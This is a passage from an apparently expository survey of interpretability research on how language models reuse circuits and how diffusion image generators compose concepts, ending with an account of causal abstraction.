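High reuse means the model relies on largely the same parts from one example to the next. A specificity gap near zero means a task depends on its own circuit no more than on the circuits of other tasks. Jaccard overlap runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The 78% for GPT-2 Medium is this kind of overlap.

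Li and Subramani estimated the effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both start from gradients, but RelP changes the rules for tracing an effect back through the network.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks: EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

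Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were very consistent across examples of the same task but hardly specific to that task. Removing them usually did more damage than removing random parts, but it harmed other tasks almost as much as their own. Neuron circuits varied greatly from one example to the next but were specific to their tasks, except in the name task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

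The choice of method had a surprisingly large effect. For heads and MLP blocks, the average overlap was 0.23 between the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task, and 0.56 between the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks. If one group studied addition with EAP-IG and another studied it with RelP, their circuits would probably be less alike than EAP-IG's circuits for addition and science questions.

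Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because there are few MLP blocks to choose from. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 parts. Only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks, but these made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. Two circuits that each take more than 90% of their parts from the same 26 blocks must overlap.

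In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, 17 parts were in all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that have nothing to contribute. The other two attended to the important words in the prompt, whatever the task. Parts like these are useful, but finding them in two circuits doesn't show that the tasks share a particular operation.

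The parts that belonged to only one of two circuits were usually not specific to that task either, because removing them tended to reduce accuracy on the other tasks about as much. Addition was the exception. Removing the parts found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks, which suggests that addition has its own machinery.

The model may use the same general method on different examples even though it reuses few neurons. If addition relies on neurons that each respond to certain numbers, as Nikankin and colleagues found, different sums will involve different neurons. In one Gemma model, Li and Subramani also treated features as the circuit's parts, as Anthropic's researchers did in their maps of Claude. The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. The main results for heads, MLP blocks and neurons held up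 when Li and Subramani replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros, but they haven't tested larger models or tasks with several steps.

### A base-10 adder for months, weekdays and hours

The case for reuse is stronger when researchers can identify what the shared part computes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this for the adder that Goodfire describes in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August, which day is three days after Friday, and what time it will be four hours after 13:00.

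Feucht and colleagues found that the model uses ordinary addition to work out which month comes six months after August, even though its vectors place the months on a circle that it could step around. It adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

They showed this by swapping vectors between tasks. First they searched for the few directions in the vector that carry the result, so that they could replace only those. When they moved this part of the vector from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, they expected the model to answer "February". These swaps worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.

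The reverse swap shows that the vector at layer 18 holds the plain sum rather than the month. The researchers moved the result of a month question into a sum. Although 3 and 15 both correspond to March, the model gave different numbers for the two cases. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of swaps, counting answers exactly 100 too high. The swap never made the model more likely to name a month.

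This account also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. For instance, the model may correctly add 10 and 20 but fail to name the month that comes 20 months after October. When Feucht and colleagues took vectors from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the swap still produced the right sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

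The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in that layer. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. The 28 include every neuron that met the researchers' threshold for months, weekdays or hours, except one for hours. The neurons form groups that work on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as in the helix account of addition. Two of them determine whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifts towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

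This fits well with what Li and Subramani found for neurons. Only one of their six tasks needs addition, and the circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except that those for the two sets of science questions overlapped. Feucht and colleagues chose tasks that could all use addition and found the same neurons in each. The two studies selected neurons differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if models reuse an operation across tasks.

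The results come from one model and only from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues also didn't work out how later layers turn 14 into February, so they traced only the first of the two operations in detail.

### Counting down to a known length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, started from a single task and looked for others that use the same parts of the model. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write, for example, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". To make "telescope" the tenth word, the model has to track how many words remain.

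Researchers ran the model on two prompts that asked for sentences with the same final word but different lengths. They moved the vector that follows the number in the shorter sentence's prompt into the longer sentence's prompt. The model then became much more likely to write the final word at the point where the shorter sentence would have ended. This worked up to layer 18, where three attention heads read the length. One head has its largest output early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end, so their combined output grows as the end approaches.

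In a second task, the prompt contained random strings of equal length but never stated the length. The model stored the length at the mark that closes each string. When the researchers replaced the vectors there with ones from shorter strings, the model expected the next string to end at about the shorter length. The three heads also read similar vectors whether or not the length was stated. These vectors lay along the same kind of curve that researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses the curve to decide where to break lines of text.

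These two tasks provide causal evidence about where the model stores the length. The evidence about the three heads is less direct, because Dunefsky and colleagues chose them by the size of their outputs and by how well they matched position to length. To find further uses for the heads, the researchers built probes from the heads' outputs and ran them on ordinary text. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and while the model processed haiku. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so the examples are worth following up but don't yet show that the model needs the heads in these cases.

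### The same heads in a different role

The same part may also behave differently in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which of the points A, B and C are connected. In one task, the models had to say whether A leads to C through B, and in another, whether A leads to C directly. The facts stayed the same, but the heads affected one another differently. In one small model, slightly changing an early head affected a later head more than twice as much in the second task as in the first.

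In a further experiment, the researchers instructed the model to read fact 1 but added a vector representing "read fact 2" in an early layer. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B then gave the answer for fact 2 on all 512 prompts where the answers differed. Two heads the researchers followed also changed what they responded to. In Gemma, fact 2's share of their response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points.

An overlap count would not detect this change, because both tasks use the same heads. A head that reads whichever fact the instruction specifies could still be reusing one operation on different inputs, just as an adder gives different sums for different numbers. The changes in how heads affect later parts are harder to explain this way. Individual heads also contributed little to the answer. When the researchers restored one head's original output, they undid less than 2% of the change in the models'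 preference between the two answers. The role of a shared head therefore depends on the parts around it, and researchers have to test that role in each task.

### Separating a network into parts

Researchers can also study shared parts by removing them. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and trained a mask over its individual weights to keep as few as possible while the network could still do one chosen subtask. They then reversed the mask to see what the network could do without those weights.

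A modular network should use different weights for different operations and reuse the same weights when it repeats an operation. The networks that researchers tested mostly kept different operations separate but did not reuse weights for repeated ones. In one task, networks calculated a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A simple feedforward network and a recurrent network, which works through its input step by step, each learned addition twice. After the researchers removed the weights for the first sum, the feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, and the recurrent network 100% of the time.

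Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for networks to bring inputs from different places to one module without also changing their form. Attention can help, as in the small transformer that used one adder for both numbers and variables. But a transformer also failed another of their tests. They trained it on commands such as "jump twice", including all the combinations, and then trained a mask on data that contained "jump" only by itself but still included the same combinations with other commands. The masked network did badly on combinations with "jump", so the original network must have used some weights only for particular combinations.

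Lepori and colleagues applied masks to tasks that combine two rules. In one task, the network saw four images and had to find the one that didn't show a shape both inside another and touching it. The researchers trained a mask to keep only the weights the network needed for "inside". If the network has a separate module for each rule, those weights alone should handle "inside" but not "touching", and the network without them should do the reverse. They found substantial evidence of such modules in many image and language models, though most didn't separate the rules perfectly. Language models first trained on general text separated them more consistently.

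The second half of this test, removing the subnetwork, is essential because training a mask with a setting for every weight could produce a subnetwork for "inside" that the original network never used as a unit. Removing such a subnetwork would be unlikely to damage "inside" while leaving "touching" intact.

### Putting the parts back together

If circuits are modules, researchers should also be able to combine them. As Li and Subramani describe, Philipp Mondorf, Sondre Wold and Barbara Plank found in 2025 that circuits for similar string-editing operations overlap and can be combined to represent more complex operations. They studied ten string-editing operations and combined their circuits using set operations such as union, which keeps every part that belongs to either circuit.

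Combining two circuits by keeping every part of both doesn't always work. *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) extracted 39 circuits from the speech model HuBERT, each detecting one English vowel or consonant. When two vowel circuits were joined this way, the combined circuit performed much worse than the separate ones. Some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the larger circuit dominated. A connection that helped to detect one vowel could also interfere with detecting another.

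Wei and colleagues therefore rescaled the circuits and merged them one weight matrix or set of connections at a time, keeping a merger only if every sound's score stayed within 0.02 of its original value. The merged circuits transcribed syllables of one vowel and one consonant with 64.8% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the separate circuits, which shows that dozens of circuits can share parts without much loss. The result is weaker evidence that HuBERT itself composes syllables. Another circuit determined whether the vowel or the consonant came first, but the researchers supplied the fixed template that put the two sounds in that order.

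Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, came closer to composing functions. They trained one network to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from pairs of seven-digit binary numbers. A penalty on the weights pushed it to use few connections. They then extracted a subnetwork for each operation and connected the subnetworks in two ways:

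first add, then multiply: a(a + b)

first square and multiply, then add: a² + ab

When the penalty was strong, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b) without further training. The addition subnetwork therefore still worked when its input came from other subnetworks, and its output could be used as input for multiplication.

The original network had already learned a(a + b) as one of its five tasks, so this was not a new ability. The researchers also chose the connections and converted each intermediate result into clean binary digits before passing it on. They scored the answers digit by digit, which is more lenient than requiring the whole number to be right. The experiment shows that the network contains parts that can be combined, but not that it combines them when it calculates a(a + b) in a single pass.

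### Shared operations and general-purpose parts

Two tasks can also share parts because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers, where the shared parts might combine the evidence or only help produce "yes" and "no".

The best remedy is to compare tasks that need the same operation but different answers. When Feucht and colleagues moved a sum into a question about months, the model named a month instead of repeating the number, so the shared part can't just be machinery for writing numbers. The same happened with weekdays. Hours are less informative because their answers are also numbers. In Li and Subramani's study, the answer format can't fully explain why the neuron circuits for the two sets of science questions overlap, because the multiple-choice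 question about colours also needs a letter as its answer, yet its neuron circuit shared almost nothing with those for the science questions.

If several tasks reuse an operation, ablating it should also leave the tasks that don't use it unaffected. For example, removing the three countdown heads should make the model misjudge the length of a sentence but not its grammar. If the model got worse at every task, the heads would be general-purpose, even if they responded clearly to lengths.

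An operation can be so common that nearly every task uses it. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the mover heads copy names in one task and colours in another, and four of the seven mover heads in the circuit for capital cities are also in both of those circuits. Finding copying in two circuits shows only that both tasks end by copying something, because the model may choose what to copy in different ways. For names, the inhibition heads steered the mover heads away from the wrong answer, while for colours, other heads directed them towards the right one.

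## Finding how image generators combine concepts

An image generator that draws a cat eating sushi with chopsticks may be combining concepts it learned separately, or its training images may have included such a picture. Companies often don't disclose their training images, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right for large commercial models. Researchers therefore mostly train small models on pictures of simple objects and choose which combinations to leave out of training.

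Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, the network receives images with varying amounts of random noise and learns to remove the noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. At each step, the network in effect estimates the score, the direction in which to change the noisy image to make it more probable:

score(x) = ∇ log pₜ(x | c)

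Here x is the noisy image, c is the prompt, and pₜ is the probability distribution of images with noise level t. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one per pixel, each showing whether brightening that pixel would make the image more or less probable. In the simplest case, the image is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with variance v. The score is then −x/v, which pulls x towards zero, more strongly when the curve is narrower.

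### The order in which models learn concepts

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images showed four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and three figures that each differed from it in one property. By about the 20th pass through the data, the model could draw the three missing figures that differed from a training figure in only one property. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle, which differs from the closest training figures in two properties.

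Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple model. Suppose a network has a probability p of acquiring each basic ability in any training step. The probability that it has all n abilities after t steps is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If a model has a 50% chance of having each of three abilities, its chance of having all three is only 12.5%. If each chance rises to 90%, the chance of having all three rises to 73%. Success on a combination can therefore stay low for a long time and then climb steeply, even if the abilities it requires improve smoothly.

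The researchers also scored the images by multiplying. Three probes estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the score was their product, so some of the jump may come from the scoring. The model had a strong bias towards red, the most common colour in training. For the small blue triangle, it learned to change the colour last, so the jump mostly marks when it learned to do that.

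In the same setup, the model could also learn a heuristic. When one value of a property occurred in training only with small triangles, the model drew small triangles for every prompt with that value, including prompts for circles. Further training on a missing combination didn't fix the problem, and in some cases the model could no longer produce combinations it had learned.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that the order in which a model learns properties depends on how much changing each one changes the image, which they call the concept signal. They trained on large red, large blue and small red circles and tested on small blue ones. When they increased the contrast between red and blue, the model learned colour sooner. When the size difference was more visible than the colour difference, the model at first generated small red circles for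 the new prompt, as if retrieving the nearest training example.

Park and colleagues then tried to get small blue circles from copies of the network saved during training. They either strengthened the "blue" component of the internal vector that represents the prompt or asked for a more intense blue. Both methods worked in all five training runs from about step 6,000 onward. Ordinary prompts worked only from about step 8,000, and in some runs they never worked.

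Neither method worked much before 6,000 steps, so the researchers weren't simply forcing blue into the picture. They also took the prompt-reading module from a fully trained network and put it into copies saved earlier in training. With that module, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. After 6,000 steps, the network already had the ability and mainly had to learn to connect the prompt to it.

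They saw a more extreme case with photographs of faces. After 2 million training steps, a model trained without images of women with hats still didn't draw one when prompted, but it did when they changed its internal vectors. Failure on a combination left out of training is therefore weak evidence that a model can't combine the concepts. The circuit for modular addition also formed before the network did well on unseen pairs, but it formed gradually, whereas Park and colleagues found a sudden change even inside the image generator.

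Incomplete training prompts can keep a model from separating two concepts. If captions rarely mention that strawberries are red, a model may learn redness as part of "strawberry" and fail to draw a yellow one. To imitate this, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from a growing share of the training prompts for red triangles. When they asked for a blue triangle, the model drew a purple one and eventually a red one.

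Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, confirmed that incomplete prompts do harm. When they randomly left out each property 10% of the time, models failed on several new combinations. They also compared diffusion models with MaskGIT, which builds an image by choosing codes from a fixed list, changing one design feature at a time. MaskGIT struggled with new combinations and improved most when they made it predict continuous values instead of codes.

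### Drawing more objects than the training images contained

These experiments measure when a model can compose concepts, but reveal little about how it does so. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, looked for the structure that makes composition possible. Bradley told each model where to put objects and tested whether it could draw more of them than any training image contained. The tests used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects.

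Three models had the same architecture and training images but differed in how they received object locations. The first received a grid marking every object. The second received a grid marking only one object, chosen at random. The third received a list of coordinates for all the objects, with ten slots filled in random order. Bradley later retrained the second and third models with an architecture that forced each part of the image to depend only on nearby pixels and nearby locations.

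The table gives the largest number of objects each model could draw at the requested places.

| Objects in each training image | Grid, all marked | Grid, one marked | List | Grid, one marked, locality enforced | List, locality enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Not tested |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | Not tested |

An automatic classifier judged 1,024 images for each setting. The criterion was lenient, since a model only had to succeed some of the time at every number of objects up to the one in the table. The differences are still large. When each training image contained one to three objects, the first model reached seven, while the third couldn't go beyond three, although it had received the location of every object.

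### Why a local score allows composition

Bradley explains the difference with a property called a local conditional score. The score at a pixel i is local in this sense if it depends only on a limited set of pixels, Nᵢ, and a limited set of conditions, Lᵢ:

score at pixel i = slope at pixel i of log pₜ(pixels in Nᵢ | conditions in Lᵢ)

In the CLEVR scenes, a condition is a requested location. For a pixel near one requested location, Nᵢ would be the surrounding patch and Lᵢ would contain only that location.

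The other half of the theory concerns the images themselves. Suppose each condition controls its own region of the image, the regions don't overlap, and what happens in one region is independent of the rest. With two objects, the probability of the whole image is then a product:

p(image | c₁, c₂) = p(region 1 | c₁) × p(region 2 | c₂) × p

Bradley proved that a distribution factorizes in this way if and only if its score is local, meaning that the score at each pixel depends only on that pixel's region and the region's condition.

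One direction follows from taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

log p(image | c₁, c₂) = log p(region 1 | c₁) + log p(region 2 | c₂) + log p

The score at a pixel in region 1 is the slope of this sum as that pixel changes. The second and third terms don't contain the pixel, so their slopes are zero and only the first term remains. Adding noise doesn't change this, because each pixel's noise is independent.

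For the other direction, assume that the score in each region doesn't change when pixels elsewhere change. Then log p has no term that mixes pixels from different regions, so it must be a sum of separate terms, one for each region. The only condition that affects a region's score is its own, so the same is true of its term. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product.

This explains how a model could draw seven objects after training on images with at most three. Near each requested location, the model applies the same rule it would apply if the object there were alone, so a scene with seven objects requires no new rule.

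Real scenes rarely factorize exactly, because objects cast shadows and can't occupy the same place. Bradley also proved that a distribution that nearly factorizes has a nearly local score, and that the approximation improves as the noise increases. The early steps, when the image is mostly noise, could therefore determine the number and positions of the objects, and the later steps could add the details that depend on one another.

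The measurements fit this account. Bradley tested for locality by measuring how much the score at one pixel responded to other pixels and to each requested location. In the model that reached seven objects, the score depended on nearby pixels and, at high noise, on nearby locations. In the second model, it depended on nearby pixels but either ignored the locations or responded to distant ones. The third model's score wasn't local for pixels or locations. Across a wider set of models and stages of training, those with a more local response to the requested locations could also add more objects.

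The retrained models are stronger evidence than the correlation, because enforcing locality let two failing designs reach nine objects. This shows that locality can be enough, but not that it explains the first model's success, since the researcher built a new architecture instead of removing locality from the successful one. The theorem is also about probability distributions, so a network could have a local score that is wrong. Locality describes what the network's output depends on, but doesn't identify the parts that compute it.

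### A mixed result for SDXL

Bradley also examined SDXL, a large text-to-image model with publicly available weights. The prompt described a dog, a horse and a cat side by side, in that order from left to right. The score at each pixel depended mostly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But each word had almost the same influence across the image, so "dog" affected the right side about as much as the left. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places, as expected if it doesn't respond to the words locally.

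Some concepts can't be local in the image. A watercolour style, for example, affects every pixel, including those of the cat. Such concepts might still be separate in the network's internal vectors, with one set of directions for style and another for animals. The theory extends to this case. It predicts that at the highest noise level, the changes two separable concepts make to the vectors should be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of zero, which is easy to test.

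For 24 concepts, including animals, art styles and foods, the average similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. Concepts from different categories were therefore more separate than concepts from the same category, but far from fully separate. The ratio of these averages was 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network and 1.42 for the output pixels, so the internal vectors separate the categories only modestly better than the pixels do. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the concepts are separable, and Bradley presents the results only as suggestive.

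### One head places the object, another draws it

To find the parts responsible, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained diffusion models built from transformers. The prompts described two objects and their arrangement, such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle", using three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations. The models' tokens are image patches, and some attention heads carry information from the words in the prompt to each patch.

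In one version, each word had a fixed random vector plus a signal marking its place in the sentence. With that signal, the model got the arrangement right 84% of the time. Without it, accuracy fell to 21%, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" contain the same words. This is another case of the binding problem, with shapes and positions instead of names and foods.

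The researchers found two heads that work in sequence:

1. A head in layer 2 compares the position of each patch with the word for the relation. For "above", the match is strongest at the top of the image and fades towards the bottom. The head uses this to write a tag on the patches where the first object should go.
2. A head in layer 4 matches the tagged patches with the word for that object's shape. It copies information from "square", say, into those patches, and the model draws a square there.

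The first head is active from the first step, when the image is pure noise. The second becomes most active a few steps later. For a relation such as "below and to the right", the first head's pattern was the sum of its patterns for "below" and "to the right", so the head also combines the parts of the relation.

Ablation supported the view that the two heads have different roles. When the researchers stopped the layer-2 head from reading the relation words, the share of images with the right arrangement fell from 67% to 33%. When they stopped the layer-4 head from reading the object words, the share with the right shapes fell from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had little effect. The smaller drop for shapes suggests that the model has other ways to get shape information.

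These ablations show that both heads matter, but not that one uses the other's output. To test that, Wang and colleagues gave the layer-4 head an artificial input that contained only position information and the tag from the layer-2 head. The patches attended to the word "square" when they had the tag and showed no clear preference without it. This is good evidence that the tag is an intermediate variable, although the researchers measured attention rather than finished images. Heads like the one in layer 2 also appeared in two smaller models. The smallest model had no such head and got the arrangement right only about 5% of the time.

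### When a text encoder has already mixed the words

Commercial image generators usually get their word vectors from a pretrained text encoder instead of assigning them at random. The encoder lets each word's vector include information from the rest of the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a second version of their model with the T5 encoder. This version performed about as well as the first on ordinary prompts but worked differently inside.

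Hiding the relation words from this model had little effect, even though only they describe the arrangement. Hiding the second shape word, "circle" in the example, cut accuracy by 50% for shapes, for the pairing of shapes with colours and for the arrangement. T5 had already put the relation into the vector for "circle", and the image model read both the shape and the relation from that vector.

The different pieces of information were still partly separable within that vector. The researchers approximated it as a sum:

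vector at second shape = shape 2 + colour 2 + shape 1 + relation

This explained 73% of the variation in T5's vectors. The researchers then subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The model moved the objects accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. Much of the combining therefore happens in the text encoder, before the image model begins.

Reading everything from one word is efficient, but small changes in wording can break it. In a test with 264 prompts, adding "the" before the second object lowered the T5 model's accuracy on arrangements from 81% to 50%, while the model with random word vectors stayed at about 85%. The T5 model still drew the right shapes and colours, but it tended to put the first object too far left. The horizontal distance between the objects should average to zero across all the relations, but the first object was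 on average 34 pixels to the left of the second in images 128 pixels wide. The extra word had changed the vector for the second shape, and the image model seems to have treated that change as part of the relation.

Accuracy on the prompts they were trained for would not reveal this difference, since the two versions did almost equally well. It is less clear how far the finding applies to full-sized models. The researchers also examined a pretrained model, PixArt-Sigma, which handled spatial relations for only 8 of 30 object pairs. Both the relation words and the object words carried information about the arrangement of the objects, and a few attention heads were strongly associated with that arrangement.

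### Learning modular addition from pictures

Placing a shape is a simple operation. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether a diffusion model can also learn an exact calculation. They used pictures of the letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22. The model received two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. For example, W and C give 22 + 2 = 24, which wraps around to 1, so the correct picture is a B.

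The researchers trained the model on 90% of the pairs and treated a pair and its reverse as one, so the model couldn't learn W + C from C + W. When each letter always had the same picture, the model showed grokking and reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs.

Inside, it used the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer trained on ordinary tokens. The attention layer represented each number by waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the MLP's neurons, these separate waves had mostly given way to products of waves from the two numbers. Kim and colleagues then measured the part of this activity that pointed towards the correct output picture. At frequency 1, it was approximately:

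138,910 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 139,849 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The two coefficients are almost equal, as they should be if the network is computing a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). The expression accounts for 95% of the variation. The rotation method therefore doesn't require a word as output.

The original design failed when each letter had 256 handwritten versions, and making it wider didn't help. With an MLP added before the attention layer, the network reached 94% on unseen pairs. The MLP grouped different drawings of the same letter together, so the attention layer received something closer to a number. A network may therefore fail to compose because it hasn't yet formed clean representations of the parts, even if its later layers could combine them.

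The researchers also used the handwritten version to test when the model does the arithmetic. They interrupted the 50-step generation at different points and replaced the unfinished picture with an equally noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model could still correct the mistake early on, but it did so less often as generation went on, and never from step 20 onward. Over the same period, the activity in the network spread from a few frequencies to many.

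Kim and colleagues describe this as an arithmetic phase followed by a visual refinement phase. The moment when the frequencies spread out fastest predicted when corrections would stop, with r² = 0.84 across different moduli and two sets of characters. The boundary between the phases is less sharp than this description suggests, because the model gradually lost the ability to correct mistakes.

The timing agrees with the other studies. In Bradley's successful model, the requested locations had their main effect at high noise, and the layer-2 head that places objects acts from the first step. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such stages. If images consist of large features built from smaller ones, generation should go through an abrupt transition, and experiments with images and text confirmed this.

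### Adding the scores of separate concepts

So far, a single network has received the whole combination as its prompt. Another approach is to obtain a separate score for each concept and add the scores together while generating the image. This resembles adding function vectors in a language model, but here there is a clear mathematical reason for it. To combine several distributions, one can multiply them, with a weight for each:

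p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × …

Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum, so the score of the combination is the same weighted sum of the individual scores. For example, one could multiply the distributions for rooms with a couch and rooms with a painting, then divide by the distribution for rooms in general, which gives it a weight of −1.

Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, identify two ways this can go wrong. Adding the scores for each concept may not produce samples from the intended combination, even if those scores are perfect (sampling error). The network's learned scores may also be wrong for the images the combination requires (score error).

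Sampling error arises because the sum is exact only for images without noise. A case with two bell curves shows how large the error can be. Let both have a mean of zero, with variances 0.1 and 10, and give each a weight of ½. For bell curves, multiplying the distributions averages the inverses of their variances:

correct variance = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/0.1 + ½ × 1/10) = 1 ÷ 5.05 ≈ 0.198

The simple procedure adds the scores at every noise level. Suppose the noise has variance 1 at some step. This raises the two variances to 1.1 and 11, so the average pull towards zero is ½(1/1.1 + 1/11) = 0.5 for each unit of distance. The noisy version of the correct combination has variance 1.198 and a pull of 1/1.198, or about 0.83, so the simple procedure pulls too weakly.

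Over the whole process, these mistakes accumulate. Suppose generation starts from noise with a very large variance T. Using the first score alone would shrink the variance from T to 0.1, a factor of 0.1/T. Using the second alone would shrink it by a factor of 10/T. With half of each score, the factors become square roots and multiply:

final variance = T × √(0.1/T) × √(10/T) = √(0.1 × 10) = 1

The resulting variance is about five times the correct one. The ratio can be arbitrarily large if the original variances are further apart. This calculation applies to the version of the sampler that adds no new randomness during sampling.

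Sampling error does not occur when each concept controls a separate region, as in Bradley's factorized images. In other cases, Feynman-Kac correction can reduce it. This method generates many samples in parallel, estimates how far each deviates from the intended combination, and repeatedly replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones.

To separate the two kinds of error, Soiffer and colleagues used two-dimensional bell curves, whose exact scores they could calculate. They compared the exact scores with scores a network had learned from 10,000 examples. The table shows the distance between the generated samples and the correct distribution, so lower is better. "Corrected" means the method used 256 parallel samples.

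| Concepts factorize? | Combination well covered in training? | Exact scores | Exact, corrected | Learned scores | Learned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| No | Yes | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Yes | No | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.82 |
| No | No | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 2.83 |

In the third row, one distribution is wide horizontally, the other is wide vertically, and their combination is wide in both directions. A typical point in the combination, such as (3, 3), is three standard deviations from the centre in the narrow direction of each original distribution. The network had few training examples there, so its scores were inaccurate. The correction made the results much worse because it relied on the same scores, so their errors determined which samples it selected.

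The last row shows that the correction removed most of the error when the scores were exact, so the method itself works. But it more than tripled the error with learned scores, because better sampling can't correct scores that are wrong where the new combination lies.

The researchers saw the same pattern in sample images of rooms. A couch and a painting usually occupy different parts of a picture, while a couch and a coffee table both take up floor space. When rooms with both objects were common in training, adding the scores usually produced a couch and a painting together but often failed to produce a couch and a table together. The correction helped with both pairs. When such rooms were rare, the couch and the painting appeared together only occasionally, the couch and the table never did, and the correction tended to distort the pictures.

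*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for better concepts to combine. The method follows a trained model's score to nearby peaks of probability and multiplies bell curves centred on those peaks. It did better than using the closest trained category, but it needs an example image of the new combination to start from.

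Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that, in cases like the last two rows, no method applied only at generation time can sample the combination efficiently. The conjecture covers only models with standard training and no design features meant for composition, so it doesn't apply to Bradley's models with enforced locality. One of those models was trained only on images of single objects but could still generate images of five, because its architecture made the score around each object independent of the number of other objects.

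## Checking what a successful intervention proves

Much of the evidence so far comes from interventions that changed an output in the predicted way. If replacing a network's representation of Boyne with that of Kafka changes the answer to 1883, Kafka's birth year, this suggests that the network finds an author and then the author's birth year. To justify that conclusion, researchers need to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, and to show that the intervention did not itself create the behaviour they were looking for.

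### Matching an algorithm to a network

The usual definition is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, and matching interventions on the two then have matching results:

map(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second does), and answers "yes" when B₁ = B₂.

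A small network, adapted from theirs, can do this for objects that are each 0 or 1. Two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Call their sum d₁, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair d₂. The output is

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

where y = 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no". On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so y = 0.01 and the answer is "no". Now replace the first two neurons' values with those from the input 1, 0, 0, 0, whose first pair differs. The algorithm then has two differing pairs and answers "yes". In the network, d₁ becomes 1, so y = max(0, 0 − 1.98) = 0, which also means "yes". Every swap of this kind gives matching answers.

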